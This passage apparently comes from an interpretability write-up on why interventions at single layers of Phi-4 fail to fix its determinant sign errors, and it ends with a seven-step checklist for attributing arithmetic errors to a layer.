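In Phi-4, the preference peaked late in 97% of the determinant errors, but the intervention changed almost none of them. About 15 layers write the sign redundantly in this model, and its preference for the written sign is several times stronger. An intervention at one layer can therefore fail even if that layer contributes to the error, because other layers may compensate for the change.

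### A checklist for blaming a layer

Before claiming that a layer caused an arithmetic error, researchers should:

1. **Make the readings comparable.** Show that one fixed probe can read unseen results both before and after the suspected layer.
2. **Choose the layer in advance.** Select it on one set of problems, then measure its effect on another.
3. **Set a baseline.** Compare the rate of broken readings with the rates expected from answer frequencies, shuffled labels and near misses.
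4. **Give the counts.** State how many right readings reached the layer and how many of the model's errors it could explain.
5. **Look at correct answers.** Check whether the layer breaks readings just as often in problems that the model solves.
6. **Undo the change.** Restore the earlier value along the number's directions and see whether the right answer returns. Repeat this with random directions and at other layers.
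7. **Count the damage.** Apply the same intervention to correct answers and report how many it spoils.
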